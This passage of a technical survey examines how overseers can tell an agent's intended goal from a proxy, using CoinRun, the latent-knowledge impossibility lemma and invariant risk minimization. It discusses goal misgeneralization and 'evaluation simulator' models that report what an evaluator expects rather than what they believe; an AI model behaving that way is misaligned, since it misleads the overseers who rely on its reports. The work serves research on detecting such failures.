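Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations favours the wrong ones, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Given the simplest explanation, a short extra instruction runs its planner on its reward function to output the policy π. Another short instruction turns π into a planner that always outputs π and needs no goal. The "fixed routine" explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing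 the signs of both the goal and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity can't separate wanting the end from wanting to avoid it. Both arguments assume a programming language in which these operations are short. MEG can't separate the two goals either, because it gives reliable pursuit and reliable avoidance the same score.

The rows all give the same predictions for everything this policy will ever do, so an overseer who only wants to predict where the agent will run doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters if someone trains the agent further, or if a second system tries to help the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any policy the second system adopts, some goal consistent with all the evidence makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

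"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable planning. Researchers make such an assumption whenever they describe the CoinRun agent as competently pursuing the end of the level. The assumption seems safe because the agent gets past obstacles so well, but its moves alone do not establish it.

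### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mainly studies how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers cannot check. It also proves a more general result, Lemma 1, which applies to the CoinRun example. Let U be the intended goal, Ũ the proxy goal and S the set of training distributions, which in CoinRun are the kinds of level the developers train on. The lemma has three premises.

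**Ambiguity** means that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies for every distribution in S. For example, when the coin is always at the end of the level, the best way to reach the coin is also the best way to reach the end.

**Substantial divergence** requires that, under some distribution outside S, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. This happens, for example, in levels where the coin is displaced and the agent can avoid it. Touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent whose goal is to reach the end must avoid it, and its best possible run earns no reward. If the agent could collect the coin and continue, some policies optimal for reaching the end would also collect the coin, and the premise would fail.

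**Indifference.** Training may produce any agent that is optimal for U throughout S.

Training may therefore produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. For CoinRun, the lemma implies that if training may return any agent that plays perfectly when the coin is at the end of the level, it may return one that runs past the coin when the coin is elsewhere.

The proof constructs an agent that pursues Ũ optimally everywhere and understands its environment perfectly. Ambiguity means that this agent is also optimal for U on every training distribution, and indifference means that training may therefore produce it. Substantial divergence means that it performs very badly on U somewhere else.

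The proof uses only half of the ambiguity premise, that whatever is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same one-way condition to define levels that fail to distinguish two goals. The conclusion depends mostly on the indifference premise, because granting that training may return any agent with a perfect record nearly grants it. The lemma rules out a guarantee against the bad outcome but gives no probability for it, so the result is weaker than the word "impossibility" might suggest.

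The paper then applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model earns a point whenever its answer matches the label. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same points. The two policies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Theorem 5.2 states that if training does not favour some capable agents over others, it may produce an "evaluation simulator", a model that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of reporting what it believes about the code.

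Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes predictable mistakes during training, such as always overlooking a certain kind of bug. A model that has learned the pattern gets more reward by repeating the mistake than by giving the true answer, so every agent that is optimal for the training reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because the model could not predict them and the true answer would remain its best guess. The reward in Theorem 5.1 is therefore misspecified, and a better optimiser makes the problem worse. In Theorem 5.2, as in CoinRun, the reward is correct on every training example.

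The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to any training strategy that uses feedback on behaviour alone, which is broader than the theorem. Such a strategy could still reliably favour honest models because of how the network learns, and it would then not be indifferent.

### Whether training is indifferent

In practice, training favours some solutions over others. Brown and Young found that their maze agents kept valuing features of the first object they learned to fetch, even after a second round of training in which those features played no part. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and the new feature less. Swapping the order of the rounds could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

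Brown and Young also predicted these preferences from an agent's training history. They simulated training with a small model that tracks a few quantities, such as how much the agent values each shape and colour, and adjusts them in the direction that would earn more reward. The predictions were accurate even for kinds of training sequence the model had not been fitted to.

Biases like these could favour either goal. If early goals also persist in CoinRun, an agent that first practised collecting coins scattered around a room might continue to seek coins in the standard levels, while one that first practised running to the right might continue to run right.

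Chance can also affect which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the maze agents that trained on a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that shrinking the image shown to the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

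The explanation seems to be that screens make yellow by combining red and green, so an agent could learn to detect the yellow line through either colour channel. Nothing in training favoured one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel barely registers a green line, so it goes for the gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of channel, though an agent's choice between the two lines explained only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. In a rare exception, just one highly capable agent out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

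These results bear on the lemma because the paper counts training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The premise therefore still holds when training has a bias that nobody understands, or when the outcome depends on the random seed. The lemma stops applying only if developers know enough about the bias to rule out the agent with the wrong goal. Brown and Young's predictions are a step toward that knowledge, but they come from small mazes and describe tendencies.

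The problem can arise even when some training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has a displaced coin. An agent that always misses those coins but is otherwise perfect still averages 9.99 out of 10, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may settle on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for the highest average reward has this weakness when distinguishing levels are rare enough. They propose instead minimising the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level. Missing a coin gives a shortfall of 10, however rarely it happens, and they prove that training which approximately minimises the largest shortfall avoids the problem. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often, but still did sometimes. The approach also requires that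 distinguishing levels can occur in training.

### Checks after training

Lemma 1 concerns what training may produce, and developers can examine the trained agent before they use it. In CoinRun, they can move the coin and watch what the agent does. They can also look inside the network, because two agents that behave identically in every training level may still compute their actions differently. The impossibility paper's proofs don't count against such internal methods, and its suggestions for future work include using them to give feedback during training.

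A behavioural test takes more care in the code example. The two policies give different answers on code that the engineer misjudges, but somebody has to know which answer is true. A second engineer could arrange this by planting subtle bugs that the first is likely to miss.

### How far observed behaviour constrains new behaviour

An overseer who can't run such a test might still try to predict its result. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour in one environment about its decisions in another. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever the model predicts will bring the most utility. They also assume that the observer can see this utility, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer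 knows nothing else about the agent's model.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
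| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose all the patients then start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so their outcomes stay the same. Nobody has seen the other three types at level 1, so B might cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. B's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points.

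Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that both match the original data exactly. In one, treatment B would now cure 80% of patients and treatment A 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A 80%. The AI could be using either model, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will prescribe.

They also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a case like this one, with a yes-or-no outcome Y and nothing else to go on, the observer can rule out d* after an intervention do(z) if some other decision d satisfies

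P_d(z, Y = 1) − P_d*(z, Y = 1) > 1 − P(z).

The left side is d's observed advantage in cases where the variable already had the value z, and the right side is the share of cases where it had another value. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out treatment A. If B still cured everyone at level 1 and A still cured half, more than two-thirds of the original patients would have to be at level 1 for the observer to rule out A.

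Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. In the next table, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the lower limit on the other treatment's advantage is above zero.

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Lower limit on B's advantage | Lower limit on A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, known utility | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1, known utility | −0.55 | −0.88 |
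| Accurate beliefs, and a proxy for health that agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Accurate beliefs, and a proxy with no known link to health | −1 | −1 |

The last row is the worst possible result, because the observed behaviour then gives no information about what the AI will do. The same happens even when the utility is known, if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how. Data from several environments narrow the limits.

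The condition can be applied to the simplified CoinRun, in which an agent sees the coin and chooses left or right once. Suppose the agent is known to want the coin, and the coin is on the left in a share q of the observed levels. If somebody then moves the coin to the left, the observer can be sure that the agent will go left only if q > 1 − q, meaning that the coin was on the left in more than half the observed levels. As q approaches zero, the lower limit approaches −1. Knowing that the agent wants coins would then not settle what it will do, because it might believe that a coin somebody has moved is worthless.

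These limits are so wide because they allow for any hidden common cause. If the observer could assume that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause, patients on the new drug should respond like patients who were at level 1 without it. B would then cure all of them and A half, so the observer could predict that the AI will prescribe B. This prediction comes entirely from the added assumption, since the data are the same as before.

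### Why capability does not settle the goal

An agent's behaviour is better evidence of what it knows when the agent is more capable. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their proof also shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. An experimenter mixes interventions in different proportions, records the proportions at which the agent switches from one decision to another, and uses them to calculate the probabilities in the model.

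However, the proof takes the agent's utility as given. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find optimal decisions for any utility defined on the same variables. An agent that understood how levels, coins and walls interact could use that knowledge either to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. The misgeneralizing agent in the proof of Lemma 1 understands its environment perfectly.

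A recovered model might still provide a clue to the agent's goal. The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, so an agent that could get the coin under any intervention would have to model what determines the coin's position. An agent whose goal was only to reach the end might not need to. A model without the coin would therefore be evidence that the coin isn't the agent's goal, but a model that included it would prove little. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to CoinRun, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment.

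In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) relate an agent's policy, goal and world model. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning can infer a goal from a policy and a world model. They prove that a policy and a goal can reveal a world model, for agents that accept a wide range of goals as instructions. An overseer who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the world model. Even with the world model, the overseer would have to assume that the agent plans reasonably well to infer its goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would still apply.

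### What a test has to supply

When two goals fit everything an agent has done, an overseer can choose between them only by creating a case where they conflict or by adding an assumption. The assumption might be that the agent plans competently, that training favours one of the goals, or that two variables have no hidden common cause. Any of these could be false without the agent behaving differently in training. Testing it where the goals conflict depends less on assumptions, because the overseer sees what the agent does.

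However, such a test only distinguishes between goals that conflict in the case tested. If an agent passes by collecting displaced coins, the overseer can add the displaced-coin levels to S, but Lemma 1 then applies to any other goal that fits the larger set, such as finishing the episode as soon as possible. The overseer therefore has to think of that rival goal before designing the next test.

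## Comparing behaviour across environments: invariant prediction

An overseer can't always build a game level that would separate two goals. Sometimes they have only logs of the agent's behaviour from several versions of a game or several sites, and nobody knows exactly how these differed. Such logs can still help distinguish causes from mere correlates. If a variable Y depends directly on X, that dependence should persist when other parts of the system change. A correlation that exists only because of how the rest of the system was arranged will usually shift when that arrangement changes.

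Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It takes a target Y, a list of candidate predictors, and data sorted by environment. For every subset S of the predictors, the statistician predicts Y from S and tests whether the relationship is the same in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors. The answer consists of the predictors that appear in every subset that passes:

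Ŝ = ⋂ { S : the test does not reject S at level α }.

The guarantee holds because the set of Y's true direct causes, S*, is one of the subsets tested and passes with probability at least 1 − α. When S* passes, the intersection of all passing subsets, Ŝ, can contain only variables in S*. So with α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable in Ŝ is a direct cause of Y.

The statistician doesn't have to know which variables changed between environments, but the changes must not affect how Y responds to its causes. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its predictors. With p predictors there are 2^p subsets to test, which is over a million when p is 20.

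One of Peters and colleagues' examples comes from experiments that knocked out genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for another gene, YPL273W. The method then identifies YPL273W as a cause, unless some set without it also passes, in which case it identifies no causes. It also identifies none when all the data come from a single environment, because the empty set then passes trivially.

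### Learning features whose relation to the target is stable

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of variables, and a screen provides only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the variables at the same time as the predictor. They introduce the problem with three quantities:

X₁ = noise with variance s
Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
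X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The environments differ in s. To predict Y, a statistician could use either variable or both, and least squares gives these coefficients:

| Predictors used | General formula | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | s/(s + ½) | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Both: coefficient of X₁ | 1/(s + 1) | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Both: coefficient of X₂ | s/(s + 1) | 1/2 | 4/5 |

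The second row follows because the covariance of Y and X₂ is 2s and the variance of X₂ is 2s + 1. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in every environment.

Ordinary training still uses X₂ because it reduces the training error. At s = 4, predicting from X₁ alone leaves an average squared error of 4, and adding X₂ cuts it to 0.8. But in an environment where s = 0.1, the rule fitted at s = 4 has an error of 0.64, over six times the 0.1 that X₁ alone would leave. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the error is enormous. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment instead of the average error doesn't help because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the errors across those environments. Peters and colleagues' procedure also fails here. It requires errors of the same size in every environment, but the errors left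 by X₁ have variance s, so it would reject even the correct set of predictors.

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, drops that requirement. It splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the raw input, and a classifier w, which computes the prediction from those features. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)
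subject to: w ∈ argmin_w̄ R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every training environment e.

The problem has two levels: the upper level minimises total error, and the lower level allows only representations for which the same classifier is optimal in each environment separately. In the example, X₂ fails the lower-level condition because its best coefficient is 2/3 in one environment and 8/9 in the other.

Solving one optimisation inside another is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They let Φ produce the prediction itself, fixed w at the number 1, and measured how much the error in each environment would change if w moved slightly:

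minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w = 1.0} R_e(w · Φ)‖² ].

This version is called IRMv1, and λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the slope and penalty are both zero there. For the prediction Φ = X₁, the slope is zero at every s. For Φ = (2/3)X₂, it is zero at s = 1, but at s = 4 it is 2 × (4/9 × 9 − 2/3 × 8) = −2.67, which gives a penalty of 7.1.

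Arjovsky and colleagues' main test, Colored MNIST, used pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled each picture by whether its digit was below 5, but flipped the label at random in 25% of cases. They then coloured each picture red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
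|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 was less accurate than ordinary training in the training environments, but it kept nearly all of its accuracy when the colours reversed. This comparison somewhat favours IRMv1, because its network was the best of many with random settings and was chosen partly for its performance in the test environment (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*). When Kamath and colleagues reran the task with random settings and a squared-error loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training. But the network with the best score on IRMv1's training objective did worse in the test environment than a rule that always outputs zero.

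### From predicting rewards to explaining actions

IRM is a training method, and in CoinRun it would naturally be used to find which features of a level predict reward in the same way in every environment. The correct answer is the coin. An overseer with a finished agent would instead look for the features that predict the agent's actions in the same way in every environment, and for Langosco and colleagues' agent the correct answer would be the end of the level. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but the overseer uses it only to diagnose the agent, which leaves the agent unchanged.

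The following derivation is for an idealised game and is not an experimental result. Suppose the end of a level is equally often to the left or right of the start, and so is the coin. Let E be the direction of the end, C the direction of the coin, and A the direction the agent takes, each equal to −1 for left and +1 for right. The agent heads for the end in 95% of levels and goes the opposite way in the other 5%, regardless of where the coin is. The average of A for a given E is then βE, where β = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

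Let r be the share of levels in an environment where the coin and the end lie in the same direction. Regressing A on E alone gives β. Regressing A on C alone gives

E[AC] / E[C²] = β · E[EC] = β(2r − 1),

where E[·] means the average over levels. This coefficient depends on r, which belongs to the environment and not to the agent.

| Share of levels where coin and end agree | Coin alone | End alone | Both: coin | Both: end |
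|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | undetermined | undetermined |

The coin's coefficient doubles between the first two rows while the end's stays the same, so the overseer concludes that the agent follows the end. If the agent followed the coin, the values in the two columns would be swapped.

The last row is the original CoinRun training set, where the coin and the end of the level coincide in every environment. Both coefficients are always 0.9, so both look stable. The regression on both variables can't separate their effects, because any two coefficients that add up to 0.9 fit equally well. Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help. The diagnosis therefore needs cases where the coin and the end are in different places, just as a direct test does. It can use cases that arose by accident, and training runs that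 include a few displaced coins would supply some.

It may not need many. If an agent has played 1,000 levels and the coin and the end disagree in 1% of them, the regression on both variables has a standard error of

√[ (1 − β²) / (N(1 − ρ²)) ] = √[ 0.19 / (1,000 × 0.0396) ] ≈ 0.07,

where N is the number of levels and ρ = 2r − 1 = 0.98 is the correlation between coin and end. That is precise enough to tell 0.9 from 0, although nearly all the information comes from about ten levels. If those ten were odd in some other way, the estimate would be wrong and the standard error would not reveal it.

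The regression on both variables gives the right answer within a single environment, but comparing environments adds a check for variables that the overseer forgot to record. Suppose the agent actually follows a tall wall. In one environment, the wall stands at the end in every level. In another, it stands at the end in only 80% of levels and on the opposite side in the rest. An overseer who recorded only the coin and the end would find a coefficient of 0.9 for the end in the first environment and, if the wall's placement were unrelated to the coin's, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the second. With only the first environment, the overseer would have confidently concluded that the agent follows the end, but the drop in the coefficient shows that it follows something else.

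Peters and colleagues' full procedure would lead to a more cautious conclusion from the same logs, because it identifies as causes only the predictors common to every set that passes the test. In the table's environments the agent goes left and right equally often, so even the empty set passes and the procedure identifies no cause. For it to identify the end, the environments would also have to differ in how often the end lies to the right. The empty set and the coin alone would then fail, while the end alone and the end with the coin would pass, and the end is the only predictor in both passing sets. When the coin and the end always coincide, each passes on its own. These two sets have no predictor in common, so the procedure identifies no cause and avoids giving the overseer a wrong answer.

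The overseer also has to choose carefully what to record and how to sort it. It should record the directions at the start of the level, because later they depend on what the agent has done. Once the agent runs past the coin, the coin is on its left, and a regression would mix up a cause of the agent's actions with an effect of them. Sorting the levels after the fact carries the same risk. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split one data set into artificial environments, but only by a variable that the target does not influence. The overseer could therefore split the levels by colour scheme, but not by whether the agent got the coin, since that depends on the agent's actions.

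Real agents may also follow rules that no single coefficient describes. If an agent goes for coins only when they are close, its coin coefficient will vary with the share of coins that are nearby. The overseer would see an unstable coefficient and might rule out the coin as a goal, even though the agent does pursue it at close range. Including distance in the model would fix this, but the overseer has to think of including it. A stable coefficient also shows only that the agent's actions depend on a variable, which could still be a cue or a means rather than the goal.

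### Too few environments

IRM is meant to spare the overseer from having to list the variables, and most of the criticism concerns whether it can. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which each label, +1 or −1, comes with two groups of hidden features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The d_e environmental features have an average that depends on both the label and the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all these features.

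If the mixture is linear and there are E training environments, they prove that when E > d_e, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and supports a useful classifier uses no environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. But when E ≤ d_e and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint. It has strictly lower error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM's objective is lower for this wrong solution.

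Unstable features can combine into one that is stable across the training environments. For example, take two environmental features, each with variance 1. When the label is +1, their averages are (1, 3) in one training environment and (3, 1) in the other, with the signs reversed for −1. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 4 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both and satisfies IRM's invariance condition. In a new environment with averages (−1, −3), the sum averages −4 when the label is +1, so this classifier usually predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages (1, 1) would have revealed the instability, because the sum averages 2 there.

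Under further conditions, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built from environmental features alone can outperform the best invariant predictor in training. This matters for the coin because its position is one of many features that correlate with success in a game. Others include walls, backgrounds, elapsed time and the shape of the terrain, and nobody knows how many such features a network's input contains.

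Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that, in a linear setting, more than d − r + d/r suitably diverse environments suffice, where d is the dimension of the input and r the rank of the representation. With d = 100 and r = 10, that means more than 100 environments. They call the result pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is lower, but it is also necessary, because below it the best solution to the stated problem is the wrong one.

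The degree of difference between environments matters, as does their number. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the Colored MNIST task and found that IRMv1 did better when the strength of the misleading correlation varied more between training environments. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that its performance can fall dramatically when that correlation is strong, and proposed a fix. CoinRun's training levels are the worst case in both respects, because the correlation is perfect and never varies.

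### Nonlinear inputs

For nonlinear mixtures, which include anything seen through a screen, Arjovsky and colleagues said they could not prove a guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a bad solution exists by constructing one. Their predictor uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those of the training environments, and all the features on other inputs, as ordinary training would. Since nearly all the training data fall in the first region, the predictor looks invariant, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows.

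Their formula for the share of training data outside the first region is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε sets the size of the region. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, that is about four inputs in a million. In any new environment far enough from all the training ones, the predictor matches ordinary training on nearly every input. If the misleading correlations are reversed there, strongly enough and under an assumption about how similar the training environments are, it gets at least about 97.5% of cases wrong.

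The theorem shows that this predictor scores almost the same as the right one on IRMv1's objective, but not that training would find it. Similarly, Lemma 1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that training reward doesn't distinguish a coin-seeking agent from one that seeks the end of the level. Kamath and colleagues add that the theorem's construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them.

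Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments, so changing the penalty is not enough to avoid the problem. Other papers change the formulation. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) treats the environments as players in a game, each with its own classifier, and looks for an equilibrium. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) takes a causal approach to the nonlinear case.

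Kamath and colleagues give a more hopeful result for the original two-level objective. Suppose inputs and labels can take only finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters (a strict form of smoothness). Then almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. If the probabilities are only continuous in those parameters, even infinitely many training environments may not suffice, because the probabilities can vary differently outside the range those environments cover. An overseer would need some reason to think that new levels vary in the same way as the old ones.

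### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 can fail even where IRM succeeds. Kamath and colleagues show this by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. They train on two environments. The digit bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both, while the colour bit disagrees 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. In the test environment, the colour bit disagrees with the label 90% of the time. They measure error as half the squared difference between prediction and label.

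| Method | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row shows the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity. This limit does worse in the test environment than ordinary training, which does not optimise for stability.

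The reason is visible in the algebra. Write a for the prediction when the digit and the colour both point to +1, and b for the prediction when the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1. By symmetry, the other two predictions are −a and −b. If the colour is wrong with probability q, the slope in IRMv1's penalty is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8q) + b²(0.1 + 0.8q) = a(0.9 − q) + b(q − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in q, so an equation that holds for two values of q holds for all of them. Matching the terms in q gives 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the colour makes no difference, and the solution is either the invariant predictor (0.8 whenever the digit points to +1) or zero. If a + b = 1.25, the solution is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the same numbers swapped. These predictions depend heavily on the colour, yet their penalty is zero in every environment. The penalty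 only tests whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would improve them. The two-level objective would also test whether changing a and b separately would improve them, and would therefore rule these predictions out.

More environments help here only if they change the average reliability of the colour. As long as the colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time, the bad solution has the lower training error, and raising λ makes the predictor rely on colour more. Even so, all three trained predictors still get the sign of the label from the digit, and differ only in how confident they are. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding pictures, IRMv1 and ordinary training performed about equally in the test environment.

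IRM has two further problems. First, its constraint is exact, so sampling error in finite data can change which predictor it selects. When Kamath and colleagues imitated this error by shifting the probabilities in three training environments by at most 0.005, the scalar version switched from the invariant predictor to one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ, or a constraint that has to hold only approximately, makes this less severe. Second, there can be several invariant predictors. In another example, two predictors are invariant across all environments, and even two-level IRM picks the one with the lower training error, although its worst-case error in other environments is higher.

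### When training environments resemble one another

In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) identify a weakness in IRMv1 that applies directly to CoinRun. They prove that if a predictor's total training error is at most δ, its IRMv1 penalty in each training environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the error's slope can change. A predictor with very low error therefore has a very low penalty, whatever features it uses. When the training environments are so similar that a misleading feature works in all of them, the objective does not penalize a predictor for using it.

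Colored MNIST partly hides this problem because a quarter of its labels are randomly flipped, so a predictor can't get a low error from the digit's shape alone. In CoinRun's training levels, the rule "the reward is at the end" is always correct, so its error and its penalty would both be zero.

Their simulations used data like the X₁ and X₂ example, with five variables of each kind and two training environments. As the environments became more alike, the error in IRMv1's coefficients for the true causes rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then to 1.42.

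Their repair also computes the penalty for imaginary environments. It weights the real environments' penalties with numbers that add up to one but may be negative, such as 1.5 and −0.5, and trains against the worst combination. To make this possible, they square each example's slope before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first. In the same three settings, the errors fell to 0.22, 0.22 and 1.01. A variant that penalises the variance between environments did less well in the simulations but better with large image networks.

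| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored clothing pictures | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with the variance penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

These figures are accuracies in unseen environments. PACS and VLCS are collections of ordinary images whose environments differ in style or source. On these, the invariance methods do about as well as ordinary training, and all of their advantage comes from the two deliberately coloured data sets. Yoshida and Slavakis also cite earlier benchmark tests in which IRM's variants often failed to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

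The repair can only enlarge differences that already exist between the environments. If two environments give the same penalty, every weighted combination of them gives that penalty too, because the weights add up to one. Combining two sets of CoinRun levels that always have the coin at the end would therefore not produce a useful imaginary environment.

### Invariant representations for policies

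Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. A block MDP (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step) is a family of environments that share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes. An example is a robot washing dishes in kitchens with different wallpaper. Zhang and colleagues want a representation that includes information about the dishes but not the wallpaper.

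When the variables are already separate, the method applies invariant causal prediction repeatedly. It first looks for the causes of the reward, then for the causes of those causes, and continues until it finds nothing new. The repetition is necessary because the variables it selects must also predict future rewards. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities.

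They tested this on a system with three variables, where the third was a noisy copy of the second and influenced nothing. After training on three environments, the method kept only the first two variables. When they then set the third variable to new values, the change added no error to a predictor based on the first two, but the errors of a predictor based on all three grew without limit.

For images, they trained a network to predict the next state and the reward, with an added penalty if a second network could tell from the representation which environment it came from. They tested it in three ways, averaging over ten random seeds:

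- In a simulation of a running cheetah, they trained on two background colours and tested on two others. The method predicted the dynamics better than training on one background, training on both together, or IRM, which learned slowly and was brittle to tune.
- When they trained a policy to imitate an expert cheetah from two camera angles and tested it from a third, its errors grew over training, but much more slowly than those of the alternatives.
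- In a cart-and-pole task, they gave the agent extra inputs that were copies of the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. They also added noise to the true state, so that the copies were the more attractive inputs. When they multiplied the copies by 3, the method's performance dropped far less than that of ordinary training or IRM.

The last experiment is the closest to CoinRun, since the agent had an easy cue and a harder, correct one. But the method could identify the copies as the wrong cue only because their relation to the state differed between the two training environments. The block MDP also assumes that whatever varies between environments has no effect on reward, which is reasonable for wallpaper and camera angles. A coin's position does affect reward, so it belongs among the hidden states that the representation is supposed to keep. Like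 an accurate world model, such a representation could serve either goal.

### Invariant reward functions

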